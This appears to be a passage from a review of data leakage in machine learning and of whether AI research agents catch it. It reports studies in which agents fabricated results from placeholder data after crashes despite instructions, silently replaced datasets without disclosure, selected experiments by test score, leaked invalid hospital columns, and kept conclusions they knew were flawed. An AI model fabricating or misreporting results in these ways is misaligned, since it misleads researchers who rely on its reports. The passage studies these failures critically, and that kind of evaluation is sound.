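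Rescaling the columns using the whole dataset and filling gaps with the median each made almost no difference. In a larger set of experiments on 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) also found that rescaling has a negligible effect, although standard references warn about this mistake most.

In Roth's experiments, choosing the best of ten model versions by their test scores added 4.0 points compared with picking a version at random. Part of that gain is real, because the best scorer is often a better model. With 10,000 rows, where luck matters much less, the difference was still 3.9 points, but choosing the best of ten random seeds added almost nothing on datasets of that size.

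Leaks can be much larger outside clean benchmark tables. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 papers that tried to recognise emotions from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They judged that 88 had at least one of four serious faults, though they often had to infer the methods from vague descriptions. The most common fault was cutting each recording into segments and then spreading those segments across the training and test sets.

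Khan and colleagues tested this themselves with 60 segments per recording, and the faulty split gave nearly 100% accuracy. When they kept all segments of a recording on the same side of the split, accuracy was about 52%, barely better than guessing. They then attached the sensors to a watermelon, labeled its recordings at random, and got similarly inflated accuracy. The watermelon test works like the shuffled-labels test. It can catch this leak because segments of the same recording share a label, so a model that recognises the recording can also predict its label.

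Two more studies measured leaks that are common in practice. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, studied predictions of which customers will leave a phone company. Researchers often balance such data by inventing extra customers who resemble the real ones that left. When Roy did this before splitting the data, about 36% of the invented training customers were blends that included test customers, which inflated the scores. Giving the rare cases more weight instead caused no such inflation. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* reports that leaky feature selection made a useless prediction of attention problems from brain scans look moderately good. The same leak barely changed the prediction of age, which already worked well. Another leak in that study, a faulty correction for background variables, lowered the scores.

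| Leak | Setting | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of one recording in both sets | Emotions from EEG (Khan and colleagues) | Accuracy from about 52% to nearly 100% |
| Gaps filled using test labels, 95% of values missing | Civil war (Kapoor and Narayanan) | ROC-AUC from 0.64 to 0.94 |
| Feature selection before the split | Attention problems from brain scans (*The effects of data leakage*) | Correlation from 0.01 to 0.48 |
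| Feature selection before the split | Emotions from EEG (Khan and colleagues) | +15 points of accuracy |
| Invented examples before the split | Departing customers (Roy) | +13 points of F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms |
| Best of ten versions by test score | 2,047 tables (Roth) | +4.0 points of ROC-AUC, partly genuine |
| Target encoding before the split | Eight tables (Sharma) | +2.4 points of ROC-AUC |
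| Random split of data with real change over time | 14 tables (Roth) | +2.3 points of ROC-AUC |
| Feature selection before the split | Eight tables (Sharma) | +1.9 points of ROC-AUC |
| Copies of 20% of test rows in training | Eight tables (Sharma) | +1.5 points of ROC-AUC |
| Gaps filled without labels, 20% of values missing | Eight tables (Sharma) | About zero |
| Rescaling with test data | 2,047 tables (Roth) | About zero |

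Filling in missing values appears near both the top and the bottom of the table, so you can't tell much about a mistake's size from its name. It matters more whether test labels, or copies of test cases, can reach the model, and someone has to read the code or inspect the data to find out.

### Errors other than leakage

The ReproHum project tries to repeat experiments in which people judge the output of language software. Reiter, who worked on it, writes in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* that the team reproduced experiments from five papers and found execution problems in every one. Such problems include bugs, numbers that don't match the experimental data and improperly removed outliers. Reiter isn't surprised, since even carefully tested commercial software has at least one bug in every hundred lines, and most research code gets no formal testing.

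Five papers is a small sample, but another ReproHum study supports the same conclusion. Belz, Thomson and colleagues found that only 13% of the papers they considered gave enough information and were practical enough to repeat. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected, which made them doubt that those experiments were worth repeating. Reiter (2024), in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful execution. He suspects that experiments scored by software are just as bad, but the project didn't test that.

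Larger reproduction efforts now use AI agents to rerun experiments, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce results from papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for special presentation. Of 167 planned reproductions, 132 ran, and only 19 matched the published number. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four agents tried to reproduce the same 100 machine learning papers, and three of them succeeded on 27, 13 and 10. Because the counts differed on the same papers, much of the failure must come from the agents.

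*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) gives a better idea of how many failed reruns point to a real mistake. Its agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers, and 85 of the checks failed. In 68 of those cases the agent saw no reason to ask the authors for anything, since a rerun can also fail because the data are private or the full experiment takes too long. After human review, 20 problems remained, in ten of the 36 papers. They included missing code, crashes and code that did something different from what the paper described. Checkers also make mistakes, and Dong and colleagues mention another project that had to withdraw its criticism of a paper because it had compared running times in different units.

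*ReproRepo* (2026) collects 7,553 reproducibility problems that people reported on the code pages of 1,149 of 12,686 papers (9%) from two leading conferences. But a paper may have no complaints because nobody tried to run its code.

### Were the checks ever dependable?

This record could mean that the informal checks were never dependable, so agents that skip them lose little. The authors, the reviewers at leading journals and two sets of critics all missed the civil war leak. Experienced researchers make such errors too. A review of computer security papers found leakage in 22 of 30, even though researchers in that field look for hidden flaws for a living. Narayanan admits on Princeton University's page to several such failures in his own applied work, and expects more.

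Most of the failures may instead come from people who never had these habits. Kapoor and Narayanan studied scientists who use machine learning as a tool, and deliberately left out research on machine learning methods and commercial engineering. They name inadequate expertise as one cause of the errors. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says researchers can avoid the vast majority of them if they know what to look for. Kapoor and Narayanan also noticed that researchers with inflated expectations look for mistakes when a model does badly and believe it when it does well, while experienced practitioners try to distrust good and bad results alike. The civil war case fits this explanation, because the people who found the leak had thought the scores were too good.

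The reviews show that publication in a good journal doesn't guarantee that anyone made the basic checks, so it would be unfair to compare agents with a researcher who never misses a leak. They don't show how often experienced people miss one. Papers describe the repaired system, so reviewers can't count the leaks that engineers found and fixed in time. The reviews also rarely record how much machine learning experience the papers' authors had. To settle the question, someone would have to plant the same leak in a project, give it to experienced engineers, to scientists new to machine learning and to agents, and count how many in each group find it.

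Readers can also seldom tell from a published paper whether a check was omitted, ignored or unreported. Khan and colleagues found exceptions in seven of the EEG papers, which gave error ranges that overlapped with chance for at least one task but never acknowledged this. In those cases, the researchers had made a check and either missed or ignored the overlap.

How much is lost when agents take over probably depends on whom they replace. In a field where half the papers have data leakage, an agent that reliably splits the data first and searches for duplicates would improve on current practice. Agents may also avoid some human slips. *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) attributes many mistakes in human evaluations to carrying out steps by hand, and recommends automating as much as is practical. Automation would not have prevented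 the error in the civil war data, where software filled in missing values in the test set as the researchers had instructed. An experienced team has more to lose by handing its work to an agent, because its habits may have been catching errors that were never counted.

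## Do agents notice data leakage?

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 study in which agents wrote solutions to 220 data science tasks. Most of the solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models and more elaborate scaffolds. Solutions with leakage tended to score higher. SnipVote is a digest of AI research written by AI models, and it carries a warning that its summaries may contain errors. The summary doesn't include how the researchers judged the solutions. It also has no failure rates, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and stronger models may still have failed somewhat less often.

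The link between leakage and score could have two causes. A leak can raise the score directly, as it did in the civil war papers. But an agent that tries more features and processing steps also has more chances to introduce a leak, and those extra features and steps may improve the model even without one. To separate the two effects, someone has to remove the leak, retrain the same model and measure how far the score falls. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with hospital data in *LeakBench*, and by one measure the score fell substantially.

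Research on agents also uses the word "leakage" for other problems. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes leaks between training and test data from cases where the agent finds a past winner's solution to its task, or where the task was in its language model's training data. A practitioner who inspected the finished pipeline could find a leak between training and test data, but would see nothing wrong with a sound method that the agent had copied.

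### Leaks that show in the code

A reader can find some leaks from the code alone, without knowing what the data describes. Suppose one line rescales every column using averages from the whole dataset, and a later line sets the test set aside. The order of these lines shows that the test data influenced the numbers the model trains on.

Agents make these errors, although they could look for them by rereading their code. *AdaPRA* (2026), which describes a system for supervising data science agents, lists leaked validation sets and unsound validation among the agents' mistakes. The most common one is stopping at the first pipeline that runs, which Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) call simplicity bias in *DSGym*. This habit probably makes leaks more likely to go unnoticed, since an agent that submits its first working version doesn't recheck the order of its steps.

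It is less clear how often agents cause this kind of leakage. SnipVote's summaries don't separate types of leakage, and Bao and colleagues exclude data-preparation leaks from their tests. A simple count could also mislead, because some of these leaks, such as rescaling the data before splitting it, barely change the score.

Leaks are also hard to count from logs. A log line with a validation accuracy of 0.94 looks the same whether or not the validation set was clean, so *AdaPRA* checks the agent's code and outputs as well as its trace. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* compared two AI judges with human experts on 50 agent runs. The judge that read only the transcript found 63.5% of the failures the experts had labeled, and the judge that could open the files and run code found 80.7%. These figures cover 45 kinds of failure, and the second judge also had a detailed rubric, so access to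 the files may not explain the whole gap. Still, a leakage count based on transcripts alone is probably too low.

Some evidence suggests that deliberate cheating is rarer than these findings might imply. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to raise the scores of scientific machine learning models, and some had gamed the evaluation in pilot runs. Three auditors, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each examined 40 runs from the main study and flagged none. All three caught the gaming in each of five known cases from the pilot, so they weren't simply lenient. But their instructions covered four kinds of cheating, which may not include accidental data leakage.

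### Leaks that depend on how the data arose

Other leaks don't show in the code. Adeniyi (2026), in *How to Detect Hidden Target Leakage in Public Datasets*, describes giving a model five columns from a dataset published by the CDC, the US public health agency, and using it to predict a sixth. The model explained 99.8% of the variation in that column. The CDC had calculated the sixth column from the other five, so the model had only learned the CDC's formula. A clean split between training and test data could not have prevented this, and the only way to find the leak was to learn where the column came from.

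In hospital records, leakage usually comes from timing, as with the antibiotics column in the X-ray example. A patient might arrive with a broken hip, catch pneumonia on day 4, go on a ventilator on day 5 and die on day 9. Staff enter the diagnosis codes after the stay, and the finished record lists the hip fracture, the pneumonia, the ventilation and the nine-day stay in a single row. A model meant to estimate, at admission, the patient's risk of death can use the hip fracture but none of the rest. The two diagnoses look alike in the file unless the hospital marks which ones were present on admission. Some hospitals do, but MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of patient records from a single medical center, has no such mark.

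Bao and colleagues call the use of such columns prediction-time leakage. They give each task a prediction time *t* and each feature *j* an availability label:

*A*ⱼ = 1 if the hospital knows feature *j* by time *t*, and 0 otherwise

A feature calculated from several columns gets the lowest label among them. A "risk score" that combines age with length of stay is therefore a leak, even though age alone is not.

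### How a search for a high score picks invalid columns

The task in LeakBench is to predict which patients will die in hospital. Bao and colleagues used 430,731 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 1.79 million from 12 Chinese hospitals, and an artificial dataset that resembles the Chinese records. They knew exactly which columns leaked in the artificial data, and they set the strength of the leak to match an earlier study of real patients.

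Their simplest agent contained no language model. It used forward selection, an old mechanical method for choosing features, which works as follows:

1. Start with no columns.
2. Train a simple model on each available column separately and keep the column with the best validation score.
3. Add each remaining column in turn, and keep whichever raises the score most.
4. Repeat until no addition helps enough.

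In ten runs on the artificial data, this method chose all three leaking columns every time, adding the first at about the third step on average. Nobody had told it to use information from the future, but length of stay and later procedures are closely related to whether a patient died, and the method has no information about when the hospital recorded them.

The validation set doesn't reveal the leak, because its patients also have finished records. The leaking columns predict death as accurately for them as for the training patients. They stop working only when a hospital applies the model to a newly admitted patient, whose length of stay nobody knows yet.

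Any system that searches for the best validation score is under the same pressure. A language model's one advantage over forward selection is that it can read a column's name and work out that a hospital doesn't know on the first day how long a patient will stay.

### What the language models did

Four language models run on local computers made little use of this advantage. Bao and colleagues gave each model a neutral prompt and one that pressed for accuracy, and every model chose at least one invalid column under both prompts. Larger models chose fewer, but one with 14 billion parameters still chose two. The agents passed between 67% and 83% of the audit's six checks, which also cover secondary points such as calibration (whether about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% die). They often got these points right but missed the invalid columns that made their models unusable.

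Bao and colleagues then tested larger models through their developers' online services, running each model ten times with each instruction. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking column.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Told only to maximise the score | Also told to predict at admission | Also warned of an audit for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
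| GPT-4o | August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |

When the prompt stated the prediction time, the two newer models avoided columns that came too late in every run, so they evidently had the knowledge the check requires. Yet they used such columns in every run where the prompt left the time out. These rates are rough because each cell has only ten runs. A result of 0 of 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, and 10 of 10 with one as low as 69%.

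It's debatable whether the agents in the first column did anything wrong. Their instructions asked for the highest score and set no prediction time, so they broke no rule. Bao and colleagues describe the problem as a badly specified objective, without attributing intent to the agents. An experienced practitioner would probably have asked when the hospital planned to use the model, or assumed that a forecast of death has to come before the end of the stay. But nobody gave the same prompt to human engineers, and some of them might also have used leaked data.

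Leakage is harder to excuse when the agent was explicitly instructed to avoid it. DeepSeek V3 leaked despite such an instruction nine times out of ten. The full logs of the August runs are unavailable, so it is unclear whether it ignored the instruction or didn't recognise that the columns violated it.

In a blinded chat run, Claude Fable 5.1, a current model, left out the invalid columns even when nobody had mentioned the prediction time. This is weaker evidence than a logged batch of ten runs. In an earlier run by hand, a Claude model built a leaking variable into new features that counted events, where someone reading the column names could easily have missed it.

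Column names seem to matter. Bao and colleagues renamed the columns in the artificial data, using either meaningless labels such as "f_01" or misleading ones, so that length of stay became a "severity index". They tested qwen2.5:14b, one of the small local models, on these versions. Among runs that produced a valid answer, it leaked in three of five with the original names, two of two with the meaningless labels and three of three with the misleading ones. These samples are tiny, but the differences are in the expected direction. An agent that recognises a leak from a column's name will be less useful on a hospital export full of abbreviations, unless it also looks up what the columns mean.

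The same small model did better as a reviewer. Bao and colleagues asked it to judge 22 finished submissions, and its verdicts on leakage matched their answer key for 86% of them. A reviewer that always gave the more common verdict might also score well, so this is weak evidence of skill. But it is consistent with the September runs, in which models used their knowledge of timing once somebody asked for it.

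DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o are old by the standards of late 2026, and qwen2.5:14b, with 14 billion parameters, is small. Their failures are weak evidence of what the best agents would do with clear instructions. Small models still matter in hospitals, where privacy rules can keep records from leaving the building. Bao and colleagues used only local models on the Chinese records for this reason. On those records, qwen2.5:14b wrote its own code and chose leaking columns, but it dropped them when told to predict at admission.

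Another limitation is that independent clinicians have not yet confirmed the availability labels, which Bao and colleagues assigned from the timing of each field. The label for length of stay is obvious, but doctors might disagree about some others.

Agents' trouble with domain knowledge isn't limited to leakage. Nie and colleagues examined agents' failures on scientific workflows and found that over 80% were domain-grounding errors, in which the agent's analysis didn't fit the science behind the data. The study is from January 2026 and predates the newest models in the table.

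### Why one metric rose by 0.38 and another by 0.07

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking columns raised AUPRC by 0.38 but raised ROC-AUC, which the agents were trying to maximise, by only 0.07. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of the model's predicted deaths that are correct, and recall is the share of actual deaths that it predicts.

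The difference arises because deaths are rare. About 2% of the MIMIC-IV patients, or 200 in every 10,000, died in hospital. Suppose a model without leakage correctly predicts 100 of those deaths and raises 400 false alarms, while a model with leakage predicts the same number with 25 false alarms.

| | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caught | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| False alarms | 400 | 25 |
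| Precision | 100/500 = 20% | 100/125 = 80% |
| Share of the 9,800 survivors wrongly flagged | 4.1% | 0.3% |

ROC-AUC equals 1 minus the share of survivors wrongly flagged, averaged over all levels of recall. If the two models differed by this much at every level, the leak would add about 0.04 to ROC-AUC and 0.60 to AUPRC. The gain in ROC-AUC would be small because there are so many survivors that hundreds of extra false alarms hardly change the share wrongly flagged.

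A modest rise in ROC-AUC is also unlikely to raise suspicion. On the artificial data, the leaking agents built on local models scored between 0.80 and 0.86, a believable range for a model of hospital deaths. A practitioner who distrusts only near-perfect scores would have accepted them. Only someone who already suspected a column would have compared AUPRC with and without it and seen the large drop.

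AUPRC makes the damage easier to see, but making it the agent's target doesn't help, because leaking columns raise it too. When Bao and colleagues set forward selection to maximise AUPRC, it again chose every leaking column in all ten runs.

Leakage also exaggerates estimates of a model's practical value. Net benefit counts the deaths a model correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If doctors act whenever the predicted risk reaches 5%, they treat 19 false alarms as no worse than one missed death, so each false alarm subtracts 1/19 of a correct one. On MIMIC-IV, the leaking model's net benefit appeared to equal 138 correct alarms per 10,000 patients with no false ones. After Bao and colleagues removed the leaking columns and retrained the model, it fell to 85.

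### An agent that leaked its own formula

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the August 2026 study of 100 research tasks, describes an agent running on MiniMax M3 that generated its own data, whereas the hospital agents used existing data. The MiniMax agent then gave its model the formula behind the data as an input, and took the match with the published paper as confirmation. The researchers named this pattern "Right-for-the-Wrong-Reason".

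An invented example shows why the match was worthless. Suppose a paper reports that a crop's yield grows with the square root of rainfall. An agent without field measurements writes a program that calculates yield as twice the square root of rainfall plus random noise. It then trains a model to predict yield and includes a column with twice the square root of rainfall. The model only has to copy that column. The share of variation it can explain is

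*R*² = variance from the formula / (variance from the formula + variance from the noise)

If the noise supplies a tenth of the total variance, *R*² is 0.9. The agent fixed that value when it wrote the program, before it trained anything. A formula using the square of rainfall would have given the same 0.9 with the same share of noise. The experiment would appear to confirm whatever relationship the agent had written down.

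Several of the usual checks would pass. The training and test sets share no rows, new random seeds give nearly the same score, and shuffling the labels brings the score down to chance. A better test is to generate data from a formula known to be false and run the rest of the pipeline unchanged. If the false formula gets equally strong support, the original result is no evidence about crops.

A reader can find this leak in the code without knowing anything about farming, but has to compare the program that makes the data with the one that trains the model, because each looks reasonable alone. In the real case, the agent also had a scheduled chance to look for the leak, because every run in the study ended with the agent reviewing its own report.

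One case can't show how common the mistake is, but the failure patterns the study identified recurred across all eight combinations of model and scaffold, including the strongest models tested. The researchers attribute this to the agents lacking a habit of checking results against the evidence and questioning how they came about. The MiniMax agent relied on agreement with the paper instead of questioning its result, even though the data could not have produced a conflicting result.

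## Do agents distrust a result that looks too good?

### Why a very good score suggests a bug

Suppose the X-ray team expects an accuracy of 85% to 92%, judging from earlier projects, and its new model scores 99%. Either the model is a breakthrough or something inflated the score. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives, shows which is more likely. The numbers here are invented. Before seeing the score, the team puts the chance of a score-inflating bug at 10%. With such a bug, it thinks a score of 99% or more has a 20% chance, and without one, a 0.1% chance. Then

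P(bug | 99% or more) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 96%

Even a team that trusted its code and put the chance of a bug at 1% would raise that to 67% after seeing the suspiciously high score. An ordinary score makes a bug less likely. If 40% of sound pipelines and 10% of buggy ones score about 90%, seeing that score lowers the chance of a bug from 10% to under 3%.

The calculated chance of a bug depends heavily on the 0.1% estimate, which comes from experience. Someone new to chest X-rays might think a model without a bug has a 5% chance of reaching 99%. The same formula then gives only a 31% chance of a bug, so the newcomer may well accept the score.

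Practitioners do catch data leaks by distrusting results that look too good. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study of people who build vision systems for cars, one participant recalled high performance on driving scenarios for which the team had little data and had expected poor results. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists take years to learn to ask of every result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. Untrained people don't do this spontaneously, and the paper argues that current agents don't do it reliably.

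### A task with a known ceiling

For most problems, nobody knows the highest score an honest method can reach. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, built a task where they knew that score. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts a row only if it meets all of several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares". Because the researchers invented the task, no language model could have memorised it from the web.

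They made 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples, then flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. In half the runs they flipped labels in all three sets, and in the other half only in the validation and test sets. If a model applies the true rule correctly to a share *a* of the examples, and a share *q* of the labels are flipped, its expected accuracy is

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

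The second term counts the examples where the model and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A perfect model scores 1 − *q*, which is 80% or 70%. With 10,000 test examples, luck can add only a few tenths of a percentage point. A much higher score requires either access to the flipped labels or different data.

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems that take a project from an idea to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in 20 runs each. They hid the noise from the agents, presented the ceiling as the best existing result, and asked the agents to improve on it.

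| Reported test accuracy | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the ceiling | 19 runs | 15 runs |
| Up to one point above it | 1 run (71.0%, ceiling 70%) | 1 run (80.3%, ceiling 80%) |
| Far above it | None | 4 runs (97.5% once, 100% three times) |

One Agent Laboratory run with clean training labels gives an example of a legitimate good result on this task. It scored 99.6% on the training set but 79.8% on both the validation and test sets. Five other Agent Laboratory runs scored within half a point of 50%, which is what random guessing would get on balanced labels. Those results deserved a search for bugs, just as suspiciously high ones do.

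### Where the impossible scores came from

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. In the runs that scored above the ceiling, the systems had used only part of the data or generated their own dataset. Agent Laboratory also did this in a run that scored an unremarkable 66%, so checking only suspiciously high scores would not have caught every case. According to its logs, it did this to speed up training or prototyping. It did not mention the change in either of its two papers, and The AI Scientist v2 only sometimes disclosed such changes.

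The two practices probably explain different scores. On a random subset of 1,000 test examples, the share of flipped labels varies by about 1.4 points, which is enough to explain a score of 71% against a ceiling of 70%. It is not enough to explain a perfect score, because with 20% of labels flipped, the chance that even 50 random examples contain no flipped label is about 1 in 70,000. The scores of 100% therefore most likely came from synthetic data, to which nobody had added noise.

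It's debatable how suspicious the systems should have been. They were not told about the noise, and a good model could learn a fixed rule about shapes and colours perfectly. But the instructions listed the best known result as 80% or 70%. An experienced researcher who beat that by 20 or 30 points with no errors would probably have checked which data the score came from, which the system could have found in its own code. The experiment was designed to detect leakage, so it is weaker evidence about suspicion. A more direct test would be to tell the agent how many labels are wrong and see how it responds to a score of 100%.

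The missing disclosure is harder to defend. Swapping the dataset to save time is normal while debugging, but the final run then has to use the real data or the paper has to disclose the swap. *Beyond Execution* (2026) calls silent departures from a planned experiment "methodological hallucinations" and warns that they matter most when agents face compute limits, missing software or failed checkpoints. After such a departure, the program still runs and produces a believable number.

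### Choosing benchmarks and metrics

A researcher can also get a flattering result by choosing easy tests. Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the symbol task, from easy to very hard, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order. They showed the best existing score for each version, which was higher for the easier ones. The systems had to pick four.

Agent Laboratory chose the first four options on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 80% when the researchers removed the existing scores. The scores did affect The AI Scientist v2, which made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see them, compared with 18% when it could not.

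That looks like a preference for easy tests, but the instructions may have encouraged it. They required a justification based partly on how the benchmarks fit the "algorithm's strengths". They also required the system to improve on the existing scores, and an easy benchmark with a high existing score leaves less room for improvement. The choice was still poor science, but not clearly self-serving.

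For the metric test, the researchers defined two variants of accuracy, neither of which is better in principle. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. They then flipped labels in a way that lowered one score more than the other. For example, when they flipped 30% of the labels on test rows containing all four shapes, a simple baseline scored 68.0% on the shape-weighted metric and 71.5% on the colour-weighted one. A system that cherry-picked would report the higher score.

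Neither system consistently chose the metric that made its results look better. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering one. When the prompt listed the other metric first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the remaining three it reported only the shape-weighted score, which was higher, but three runs are too few to suggest a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used substitutes such as F1 or the training loss. These choices look careless rather than dishonest, though a reader of the generated paper would have trouble telling which they were.

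### Selecting by test score

The clearest bias was in how the systems chose which experiment to keep. Both use a language model to compare finished experiments, and both give it the test scores. Because of this post-hoc selection, the chosen experiment's test score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance, just as when someone picks the luckiest of fifty X-ray models by their test scores.

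To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects. The experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. The researchers then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst score, and changed nothing else. They ran the selection step 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed scores. A judge that did not use test scores would have chosen about the same experiments in both cases.

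| Rank by training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst experiment to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory was less affected, going from 1% to 10%. Under the reversed scores, the model that did worst on its own training data did best on new data. That should make a practitioner look for a mistake, but the judges often chose that model as the winner.

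Real experiments rarely have such contradictory scores, so these percentages don't show how much selection inflates a typical paper. MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions used to test agents, gives a rough indication. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

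Even when the test set is hidden, a search for the best validation score also finds bugs. If each version of a program has a 2% chance of containing an error that greatly inflates its score, the chance that at least one of 50 versions has such an error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. That version will probably rank first. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language models wrote solutions to a genomics problem, and the winner was the one with the best score on a quick proxy. One pool of 114 solutions contained a faulty one with the top proxy score. The more solutions the researchers drew from that pool, the worse the winner did on a fuller benchmark. In another pool, which had no such solution, drawing more helped until the gains levelled off.

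*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the highest scores came disproportionately from runs that broke the rules, and recommends auditing runs before ranking them. The Bayesian argument also applies to a leaderboard, where the winning entry is the one that most needs checking. A scaffold that simply keeps the winner accepts that entry unchecked.

### Scaffold or model?

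The scaffold is mainly responsible for the leak of test scores into selection, because its code determines what the judge sees. A developer can therefore fix the leak without a better model. In the system that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built at Meta, the scaffold divides the labeled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to score candidates during the search and 10% to choose the final one. The scaffold does the scoring in a separate container, and the agents see the search score but not the labels used to compute it. The test scores never reach the agents or the search. This design would also have prevented the scores of 100% on homemade data, since an agent can't choose the data it is scored on. It does not make the agent more suspicious of high scores, and a wrong label in the original data would still make the scores misleading.

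Picking the first items on a list, replacing the dataset and failing to mention the replacement look more like faults of the model, although a scaffold could check for all three. Dividing the faults between model and scaffold is partly a judgement, because Luo and colleagues did not run different models in the same scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also attributes much of the problem to the base model. This includes its findings that, on tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the traces and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%.

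Luo and colleagues used each system's default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the code writer in The AI Scientist v2. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models. The selection flaw could still reappear in any new scaffold that shows test scores to its judge.

### Results that no experiment produced

Sometimes a result looks too good because the agent made it up. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops and had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real runs. The often-quoted figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks, which the researchers chose by hand. Even with a random sample of ten, the true rate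 could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

In the logs, this tended to happen when a program crashed or a software package was missing. The agent generated simulated results instead of reporting that the run had failed, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate any. Suspicion would not have helped the agent, since it had written the code that produced the fake numbers.

Suspicion helped the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers and not the code. One objected that the paper reported 0.65 for random sampling, which should score close to 0.5. Another noticed unrealistic *R*² values. An automated judge with access to the code found more cases, as one would expect, because a reader has no reason to question a fabricated number in the normal range. In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues found faked results, some of them near-perfect, in almost all of the ten papers by The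 AI Scientist v2.

Newer models differ widely on this. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents open scientific problems and grades their submissions against a list of integrity requirements. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 met 65% and Claude Opus 5 met 60%. Across all the agents tested, 114 submissions failed on integrity. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), most of these failures involved claims of work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents ran in different scaffolds, so the models may not account for the whole gap.

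### Do newer agents act on their doubts?

Many 2026 agents notice when something is wrong. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found that in 82.5% of 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its own review but left its conclusion unchanged. This was the most common failure. Agents showed a general lack of scepticism in 39.4% of runs, though the researchers are less confident in this category because it is harder to judge. The agents included Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.

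One of those agents had the kind of expectation needed to suspect a result. It was predicting how much energy a building's heating and cooling would use, and found that a small, interpretable model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network explained only 7.6% of the variation, and the agent noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%. In its review, it wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline with a single line of code. It did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% reduction in error.

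*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested whether agents change their answers to biological data problems when the evidence changes. The agents saw each problem with its key evidence intact, removed or reversed. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the rows and renaming identifiers, left the answers as stable as simple reruns did, with 98% agreement. When the key evidence was removed, the Claude agents noticed but mostly kept the expected answer, and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often kept their answers even when the evidence was reversed. The test covered at most 18 tasks per benchmark, and none involved an impossible score, but an agent that keeps its answer after the evidence is removed is unlikely to reject a result because it looks too good.

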